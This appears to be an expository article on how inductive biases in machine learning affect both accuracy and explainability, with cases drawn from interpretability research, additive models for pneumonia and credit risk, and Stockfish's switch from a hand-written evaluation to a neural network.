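# Inductive biases as a route to both performance and explainability in machine learning models

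## What inductive biases are and how they bear on explanation

In machine learning, an inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning algorithm prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the format of the data, the design of the model or the training procedure. The idea goes back to a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Gordon and Desjardins, who later widened his definition, quote it as covering any basis for choosing a generalisation "other than strict consistency with the instances". Mitchell also argued that every learner needs an inductive bias. *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020) reproduces a passage in which he compares an unbiased learner to a program that only stores and looks up its training examples, and so has no basis for handling new cases.

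Researchers mostly choose inductive biases to improve performance, since a good bias lets a model reach the same accuracy from fewer examples. But the choice also affects explainability, which is how well a person can say and check why a model gives a particular output. Some biases improve both performance and explainability, while others improve one and worsen the other, and it is often hard to tell in advance which will happen.

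### Four rules that fit the same six cases

Suppose a learner has to predict yes or no from three yes/no inputs, A, B and C. Three such inputs make eight cases, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The learner has seen six of the eight. The answer was no in the four cases where at most one input was yes, and yes for A with C and for B with C. It has not seen A with B, or all three together. Each of those could go either way, which leaves 2² = 4 rules:

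| Rule | A and B only | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| At least two inputs are yes | yes | yes |
| Exactly two inputs are yes | yes | no |
| C is yes, and so is at least one other | no | yes |
| C is yes, and so is exactly one other | no | no |

All four rules fit the data perfectly, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them. The rules also explain the data differently. Under two of them, the answer for A with C is yes because of a count, while under the other two, C is necessary for the yes.

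Assumptions can settle which rule to choose. If the three inputs are interchangeable, the two rules about C are eliminated. If an extra yes also can never turn a yes into a no, only "at least two" remains. Neither assumption came from the six cases. If C really is special, the learner will be wrong about A with B, and repeating the same six cases will not reveal the mistake.

### No free lunch, and what does not follow

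Across the four rules in the table, every learner gets an average of exactly one of the two unseen cases right, whatever it predicts. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner has the same average accuracy, 50%, on unseen examples over all binary classification problems (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023). *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for k possible labels, in which the average error is (k − 1)/k.

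The theorem averages over all conceivable labellings with equal weight, and nearly all of those are noise, so it does not imply that each task needs its own tailored learner, although people often read it that way. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Of all bit strings of a given length, at most one in 512 can be described in a string at least ten bits shorter. Real datasets compress far better than that, so a learner that favours simple rules can do well on a great many of them. In one test, they reshaped rows of tabular data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the reshaped data had no spatial structure.

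Neural networks have other inductive biases besides simplicity, however. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that networks are biased toward simplicity but allows that the training procedure may add other biases. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) describes networks trained on artificial data with several usable cues, one of which needed only a straight boundary to separate the classes. The networks did not always use that cue, as they would have if simplicity were their only bias. This matters for explanation because two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different cues.

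### Where assumptions enter, and how firmly

A designer can build an assumption into the input format (a chess position as a grid of squares or as a line of text), into the architecture, or into the training targets, by training the model to predict extra quantities besides the one of interest. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss favours small weights, and stopping training early has a similar effect. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also favours some solutions over others. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, list many such influences and point out that designers do not intend all of the resulting preferences.

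An architecture can build in strong assumptions about its input. For example, a layer might read one number for each square of a chessboard and write one number for each square. If every output may depend on every input, the layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. A 3×3 convolution computes each output from only the square itself and its immediate neighbours, which leaves 484 connections after allowing for the edges of the board. This restriction expresses locality, the assumption that nearby squares matter most to each other. The convolution also uses the same small grid of weights at every square, which reduces the 484 weights to 9 and expresses translation equivariance, meaning that when the input pattern shifts, the layer's response shifts with it.

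This is a hard constraint. No quantity of data can make that single layer link a1 to h8. A soft preference only makes some solutions less likely, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how to turn the one into the other: keep all 4,096 weights, but penalise the size of those that a convolution lacks and the differences between those that it would share. His running example is a polynomial, a sum of terms wⱼxʲ, fitted with the loss

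data misfit + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 1,024 times as heavily as a constant term of the same size. The fit is a line when the points lie on one, but it can still use the higher terms, with a penalty, when a line is not enough. Wilson fitted a second-order polynomial, a plain fifteenth-order one and a penalised fifteenth-order one to three problems with varying amounts of data, and the penalised version did as well as or better than the others throughout. He also cites work on molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation. In that work, a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well as a built-in guarantee, and it did much better where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

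Wilson concludes, from an argument about generalisation, that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. For explanation, however, a hard constraint is attractive because an engineer can state it before training and rely on it afterwards, whereas somebody has to check whether a trained model follows a soft preference. Even a hard constraint may not hold fully in practice. Wilson points to a finding that trained vision transformers, which have no hard translation constraint, can preserve translation symmetry more exactly than convolutional networks, because sampling artefacts in the latter break the symmetry that their design is supposed to ensure.

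### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network stacks convolutional layers, each with many small filters that respond to different patterns. Every 3×3 layer extends a unit's view by one square in each direction, so information needs seven layers to cross a chessboard from a1 to h8. Early layers can pick up only small patterns, which later layers combine into larger ones. The survey *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) attributes the success of this design on photographs to the fact that neighbouring pixels vary together and the statistics of an image are much the same all over it. The design suits a chessboard less well, because a bishop can attack from seven squares away and a white pawn on the seventh rank plays a very different role from one on the second. According to the survey, a badly matched bias can hurt performance by constraining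 the model too much.

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation, assumes much less about distance. It divides the input into tokens, such as word pieces or board squares, and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each. In an attention layer every token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and gives each token the weighted average of the values:

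Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where d is the length of a key. Any token can thus draw on any other in a single step. A small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each token separately; discussions of a transformer's "neurons" usually mean the hidden units of these MLPs. Both parts add their results to the token's vector, and the running total goes by the name of residual stream. Since attention by itself treats the tokens as an unordered set, the designer has to add information about position. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models", because one can look at the weights. Those weights show where a token took information from. What the network then did with it is another matter.

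Models with weaker inductive biases need more training data. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) split images into patches and gave them to a transformer as tokens. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best of them, a result often cited by advocates of scale over built-in knowledge. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) goes further by making every pixel a token, which removes locality from the design, and reports better results than baselines that kept it. These findings fit the description of biases that Goyal and Bengio adopt, "training data in disguise", because a bias adds less when there is more real data. Its advantage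 for explanation need not shrink in the same way, though, since more data does not by itself make a network easier to interpret.

### The vocabulary of game-playing systems

Board games supply much of the evidence on these questions, partly because the rules are exact and a strong program can check the answers. A game network typically outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the game's result. In self-play, the system trains on games against itself, so it needs no records of human games. Most strong programs add tree search, which examines future positions before choosing a move. The search uses the policy to select moves to examine and the value to evaluate the positions where it stops. A searchless player uses only the network's direct output. Search also affects explanation, because part of the reason for a move then lies in the lines the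 program examined and not in the network.

Elo points measure playing strength. A player who leads by D points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. This is 64% for a 100-point lead, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

Some models have a form that a person can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of points. This built-in explanation is faithful because it is exactly what the model computes, though it may still be long or rely on misleading inputs. Other models are explained post hoc, by applying a separate method to the trained model, and the resulting explanation can be wrong about the model. Four such methods recur in research on networks.

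A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activations, such as whether a knight is under attack in a chess position. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular part. The researcher removes the part, or sets its output to zero or to an average, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A large change shows that the part mattered. A small change is harder to interpret, because other parts may compensate for the missing one.

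In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output moves towards that of the first run. If it does, the component carries information about the difference between the inputs. With enough ablations and patches, the researcher can try to isolate a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour.

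A transcoder is a wider substitute for a network layer. It is trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few of its many features active at a time, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder is similar, but it reconstructs a set of activations rather than imitating a layer's computation. In both cases, researchers interpret the substitute rather than the original network, so their interpretation is only as reliable as the substitute is accurate.

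### Superposition

Researchers turned to such stand-ins because single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. Its model compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions, then approximates the original list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the model kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored more than two when each was rarely active.

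Five features can be represented in two dimensions by directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours have readings of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the other two have negative readings. A bias b of −0.31 and the ReLU remove all the false readings and leave a weakened but correct signal. But if the first and third features are active together, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent second feature has a reading of 0.62 and is the only one left after the bias and ReLU. The scheme works if such collisions are rare enough to tolerate, though neither dimension stands for anything in particular.

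Elhage and colleagues add that architecture affects whether features line up with individual neurons. Applying an activation function such as ReLU to each neuron separately sets the neurons' directions apart from other directions, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. They found that features often still don't.

Researchers disagree about how far superposition explains real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. He found almost no readable neurons in the model's last layer. With architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If this result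 holds up, it is a clear case of design choices made for performance accidentally improving explainability.

For language models the evidence is more mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also describes neurons as sparse and predictable, but its sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23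 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token (37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model, 21.5% in the largest), but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, which leaves more to interpret. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that compression occurs in the residual stream, where space is short, but that little occurs in the neurons, where the interference would do too much damage.

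### Two ways a bias can help explanation

An assumption can tie the internal parts of a model to things people can name. *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* describes a network for gene-activity data whose designers wired its inputs to follow the groupings in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. A chess transformer with one token per square has a similar advantage, since each attention weight links two named squares. The names identify where a part gets its information, but researchers still need probes and ablations to find out what it computes. The wiring also reduces the model's capacity, which hurts performance if the catalogue is wrong or incomplete.

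The other way is to narrow the set of solutions that the model might have learned. In the example with A, B and C, two assumptions reduce four candidate explanations to one. Anyone who knows that a model satisfies those assumptions knows much of what it does before probing it. However, a false assumption produces a bad model that is still easy to explain.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that inductive biases are necessary for one popular goal, which is to find, from unlabelled data alone, the separate factors that generated the data. For pictures of objects, for example, one internal coordinate might represent size and another brightness. The theorem states that for two or more independent factors z whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions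 f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when size and brightness are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation. Rotating the axes by 45° gives the new coordinates (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that takes these mixed coordinates, rotates them back and draws the picture will produce the same pictures as the original generator, equally often. For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each factor to its percentile and each percentile to the matching point on a bell curve, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes every coordinate with every other, and then undoes the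 conversions. The conversions act on one factor at a time, so only the rotation or reflection mixes the factors.

A learner that sees only pictures therefore cannot know which set of coordinates to recover, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that unlimited data would not help. The task may still be possible in practice, because the theorem covers arbitrary generators with independent factors, and real ones may have structure that a learner can exploit. It can do so only if it has a bias that matches the data.

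The biases in use at the time did not reliably separate the true factors. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Most of the methods encouraged coordinates to be independent, but by the argument just given, independence cannot distinguish the true factors from a rotated mixture. The choice of method accounted for 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. There was no dependable way to identify the good runs without labels. Better separation also did not reliably let a later classifier learn from fewer examples, which had been one of the main arguments for it. The experiments did not test whether people found the separated models easier to understand.

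## Additive models and small rule sets in medicine and credit

Many people who build prediction models believe that they must give up interpretability to gain accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", a line that Rudin (2025) quotes and disputes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Medicine and credit are good fields for testing this belief because much of their data comes in tables with one row per patient or borrower and columns whose names people already understand. People can understand a model of such a table directly if its form is simple enough, so the question is how much accuracy they lose by using a simple form.

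### One curve for each input

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. With a few pairs of inputs included, the formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For a yes/no outcome, E[y] is the probability p of a yes, and g turns it into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that can bend to fit the data, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that a person can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

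The inductive bias of additive models strictly limits how inputs combine but assumes very little about the shape of each input's curve. Suppose that risk is high when a patient has exactly one of two conditions, A and B. In any sum f(A) + g(B), the scores for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as the scores for "only A" and "only B", so no choice of curves can put the first two below a threshold and the last two above it. Adding a term for the pair solves this, but pair terms are not enough for three conditions if risk is high whenever an odd number of them are present. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes how additive models lose accuracy on datasets dominated by interactions among many inputs.

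The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used modern version. It builds its curves by boosting, which means adding many small corrections in turn. Each correction is a shallow decision tree that uses only one input and is fitted to the remaining errors. The trees for age, for example, add up to a stepped curve for age. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fits the single-input curves first. It then ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and adds as many of the top pairs as help on held-out data. The researchers fitted the model to 100 random resamples of their data, which gave them error bars, and averaged the results. Finally, they shifted every curve so that its average over the training patients was zero.

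The prediction for one pneumonia patient might then look like this. The baseline and the figure for age come from Caruana and colleagues' model, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Term | Contribution to log odds of death |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Low diastolic blood pressure | +0.80 |
| History of asthma | −0.25 |
| All other terms | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.30 |

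The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^1.30), or about 21%, compared with 10% for the baseline alone. Adding one point on this scale multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Nothing else enters the prediction, so a doctor can check every part of it and would probably object to the line about asthma.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.) A less accurate system learned readable rules, one of which surprised the researchers by predicting a lower risk of death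 for patients with asthma.

The data did contain this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to keep asthmatics out would have denied them the care that made their risk low. The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma but had no good way to find out what else it had learned, so they went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression.

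Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 46 inputs and 10 pairwise terms to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small and come from a single test set of 4,352 patients, so the evidence that the additive model did at least as well as the others is stronger than the evidence that it did better. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, slightly more than the additive model's margin of 0.014.

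The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, probably because those patients also received earlier or more intensive care. Nobody in the original project had noticed these last two patterns. Caruana later wrote, in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but that the rule-based system had produced no rule to alert the researchers to it.

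An expert can correct the model by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it. In the example above, deleting the term raises the patient's risk from 21% to 26%, and changing it from −0.25 to +0.25 raises the risk to 31%. Each curve averages zero, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. A replacement value has to come from medical judgement, because the data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment. Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited version a good model for insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they normally get.

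The curves also exposed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute because the database stored every normal rate as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as a possible reason for the first jump and say the second may be an artefact.

They then applied the method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 inputs and nearly 200,000 training patients. The additive model had an AUC of 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for boosted trees. But the additive model had 4,456 terms, and no one will study that many graphs. The researchers instead sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's score and looked at the largest few, so they read only part of an explanation that is exact in principle.

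### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further than Caruana. She holds that for most tables with noisy outcomes there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that black boxes therefore have no place in such high-stakes decisions. She formed this view while working on New York's power grid, in a project that began in 2007. Her team had to predict manhole fires and explosions from repair tickets and cable records, some dating from the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says that accuracy then rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. A black box retrained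 on the corrected data might have improved too, so the episode is mainly evidence that a readable model helps people find errors.

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he was comparing the wrong simple models. He was considering linear models and trees grown by his own algorithm, CART, which chooses the best split at each step and never revisits it. Take again the case where risk is high when exactly one of two conditions is present. If the four combinations are equally common, neither condition predicts risk alone, so splitting on either one first does not improve CART's predictions, even though a tree with two levels fits perfectly. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole, using mathematical bounds to rule out large groups of candidates without checking each one. Rudin reports that they take seconds or minutes even on large datasets. Such a tree is a small set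 of rules, because each path from top to bottom is one if–then statement.

Her theoretical argument rests on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from the Japanese film *Rashomon*. It contains every model whose error on the training data is close to the lowest possible:

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ}.

Here F is the class of models, L̂ is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest training error, and θ is the tolerance, for example one percentage point. The four rules about A, B and C that fitted the same six cases form a small Rashomon set with θ = 0. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the Rashomon set.

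Rudin argues that if the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose it contains a complicated polynomial and every function within a certain distance of it. Some of those functions are smoother, and if the distance is large enough, one may be a polynomial of lower degree. This works only for problems where the simple class can closely approximate the functions in the complex one.

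### How noise enlarges the set

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why Rashomon sets are often large for data about people. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay because one later loses a job.

Their argument starts from the variance of a model's errors. Suppose a model is wrong on a fraction L of cases, and noise flips each label with probability ρ, where ρ is less than one half. The error rate becomes L + ρ(1 − 2L), which is closer to one half. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, which is greatest when the error rate is one half. With L = 0.10 and ρ = 0.20, the error rate rises to 0.26 and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The theorem requires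 at least one model in the model class to do clearly better than chance. Other versions of the theorem cover noise that depends on the input and noise concentrated near the boundary between the label classes.

Higher variance makes it harder to judge a model from its training data. For a finite class of models, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in the true Rashomon set, meaning the set defined by errors on the whole population:

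L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(R/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(R/δ)).

L(f) is the true error, n the number of training examples, R the number of models in the set and σ² the largest variance among them. If log(R/δ) is 10 and there are 1,000 examples, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 increases the permitted gap from about 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, the permitted gap is only about 0.6 points at the higher variance, so noise becomes a weaker reason to prefer simple models as datasets grow. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a larger permitted gap does not prove that the actual gap will be larger.

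The next step, which is not a theorem, is that an analyst who sees a model do well in training and badly on held-out data will normally switch to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to four real datasets and choosing the depth of a CART decision tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on held-out portions of the data. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

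Finally, they show that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. The proof covers complete decision trees of depth d on yes/no inputs, and it has three conditions:

- There are fewer than 2^(2^d) inputs, which is 256 for depth 3.
- Every leaf of every good tree classifies at least θn more training points correctly than incorrectly.
- At least d of the inputs are so uninformative that no tree built from them alone is in the set.

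The ratio is then larger at depth d than at depth d + 1. The researchers found the same pattern on 19 real datasets, using trees and sparse linear models.

A large ratio does not by itself mean that simple models are good, because each class is judged against its own best member. If all trees of depth 1 are equally poor, their ratio is 100%. The comparison with complex models comes from the analyst's step, where held-out data have already shown that the simpler class predicts at least as well. The paper's evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. In one experiment, adding up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets increased the number of good depth-4 trees on average. The paper's only proof of a direct link is for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, when the noise is in the inputs.

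The argument fails when the outcome is a complicated function of the inputs with no randomness. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) applies this to post-hoc explanation. A trained network's outputs are such a function, so a simple imitation of the network will generally lose accuracy. It can therefore be easier to find a simple model that predicts patients' outcomes well than one that reproduces a network's predictions about the same patients.

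### How large the gaps are

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. It used Elo ratings, treating each dataset as a match between every pair of models, and fixed an untuned random forest at 1000. With tuning and with several versions of each model combined, linear models scored 919, EBMs 1292, the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost 1446 and 1489, and the best neural network 1569. CatBoost's 197-point lead over EBMs means it should beat them on about 76% of datasets.

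Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so the scores on individual datasets are more informative about the price of an additive model:

| Dataset | Measure | Linear | EBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| Give Me Some Credit | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| German credit | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
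| Diabetes diagnosis | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.835 |
| Diabetic patients, readmission | AUC | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Maternal health risk | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.459 |
| Airfoil noise | Typical error (lower is better) | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.330 |

On the first six, the EBM is never more than 0.008 behind CatBoost, and twice it is slightly ahead. Linear models trail CatBoost by more than that on most of the six, which supports Rudin's complaint that Breiman's simple models were too simple. On airfoil noise, a physical measurement from wind-tunnel tests, the EBM's typical error is 45% larger than CatBoost's. That fits the argument about noisy data, but subject matter is not a reliable guide to how well the EBM will do, since the maternal health risk data also describes patients and the EBM does much worse there.

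Pretrained models have since raised the standard. These networks are trained on many tables, then make predictions for a new table by taking its labelled rows as input. One of them, TabICL, scored 0.788 on credit-card default in TabArena without any tuning. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the newer TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets of loan defaults. EBMs roughly tie with CatBoost on credit data, so they are probably now behind the best model, though a count of wins does not measure the size of the gap. Pretrained networks can also produce additive models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which outputs the curves of such a model in a single pass.

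The evidence for small trees is less direct. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods, including optimal sparse trees, on 216 datasets, but included no black boxes. EBMs ranked first at predicting quantities but led only slightly at yes/no classification, where the other methods, including optimal trees, were mostly too close to rank. Together with the TabArena scores, this suggests that a small tree often performs nearly as well as a black box on yes/no questions, but neither study measured that gap. *BAM* (2026) reports that a drastically simplified additive model matches ordinary ones and comes close to those with pairwise interactions. The review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) found that neural networks had an advantage over additive models on larger tables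 with more columns, but that this advantage has shrunk in recent years.

### Overlapping inputs, human readers and data without noise

An additive model's curves can mislead when its inputs overlap. If two inputs always have the same value, one can add any function to the first curve and subtract it from the second without changing any prediction. Real inputs rarely overlap completely, but they often overlap substantially. For one patient in the readmission study, the largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever (0.31), in the last 12 months (0.30), in the last 6 months (0.28) and in the last 3 months (0.21). The total shows that frequent stays raise this patient's risk, but the division among the four terms means much less, because another fit could have split the same total differently. Overlap also makes the model harder to repair, because after an expert deletes the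 asthma term, part of the same pattern may remain in the term for chronic lung disease.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports a related result for bicycle rentals, where additive models with similar accuracy had visibly different curves. This is an awkward consequence of Rudin's argument. Having more good models makes it more likely that one of them is simple, but it also leaves less reason to take that model's account of the data as the right one.

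Simple models also do not always help people judge better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a model with two inputs and visible weights were better at predicting its output. However, they did not follow its advice more closely, and people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, were experts inspecting a whole model before anyone used it. A readable form may be more useful for that kind of audit than for decisions on single cases. Benchmarks cannot settle this. Billa and colleagues, for example, use the number of nodes in a tree as a stand-in for how hard it is to understand.

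Rudin accepts that images and text are different. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so the label has almost no noise, and very large networks dominate such problems. An additive model would explain little there anyway, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel has no meaning a person could check. Board games also lack this noise. The result of a chess position is fixed under perfect play, so there is no noise to justify expecting a short, readable formula to evaluate it as well as a complex model.

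## Chess engines that replaced hand-written knowledge with learning

For decades the strongest chess programs used a readable formula to evaluate positions and relied on search to make up for its errors. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, had one of the best of these formulas. In 2020 its developers replaced the formula with a small neural network for most positions, and in 2023 they removed it entirely. They test changes over tens of thousands of games, so their records show the gain in strength to within a few Elo points, but nobody has measured the loss of explainability as precisely.

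### A score made of named terms

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, which its developers call "classical", gave a position s the score

score(s) = Σ wᵢcᵢ(s),

where each cᵢ measured one concept from chess teaching. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, lists 13 of them. Material adds up the values of the pieces, mobility counts the safe squares they can move to, and the pawn term penalises weaknesses such as doubled or isolated pawns. The developers had tuned the scale of each term in advance, so every weight wᵢ is 1. This is close to the additive models used in medicine, except that experts wrote the terms and a program only adjusted the numbers inside them.

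Each term has a value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the engine blends the two according to how much material is left. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces the engine's output for a position in which Black has an extra pawn and the other pieces are equal. In pawns, with positive numbers favouring White, the terms include:

| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
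|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance (bonuses for combinations of pieces) | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawn structure | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights, bishops, rooks and queens | +0.06 | −0.26 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Sum of these terms | −1.41 | −2.11 |

Halfway between middlegame and endgame, these terms come to −1.76, though the full evaluation also has terms for space and for how winnable the position is. White's pieces are more mobile, but Black's extra pawn and passed pawns outweigh that. No post-hoc method is needed to see that Black's middlegame lead would fall from 1.41 to 0.62 without the passed-pawn term.

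The table faithfully explains the score of one position, but the engine chose its moves after scoring millions. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2022 article by Derek Metcalf in The Gradient, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that much of the old evaluation's immediate judgement was wrong and that search corrected it.

### A small network built for speed

The replacement is an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, which Yu Nasu invented for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (Goucher, 2021) describes an early version. It has about 41,000 inputs for each king, each standing for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". The first layer turns each king's inputs into 256 numbers, and three much smaller layers turn the resulting 512 numbers into a single score.

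This design still contains assumptions about chess. Every input includes a king's square, so a knight on f4 has a separate set of weights for each square the king might occupy. The designers assumed, as any chess teacher would, that a piece's value depends on where the kings are, but the network learns how during training. They also assumed that the two sides are interchangeable. The network describes pieces as "mine" and "theirs" and turns the board around for Black, so the same weights serve both players.

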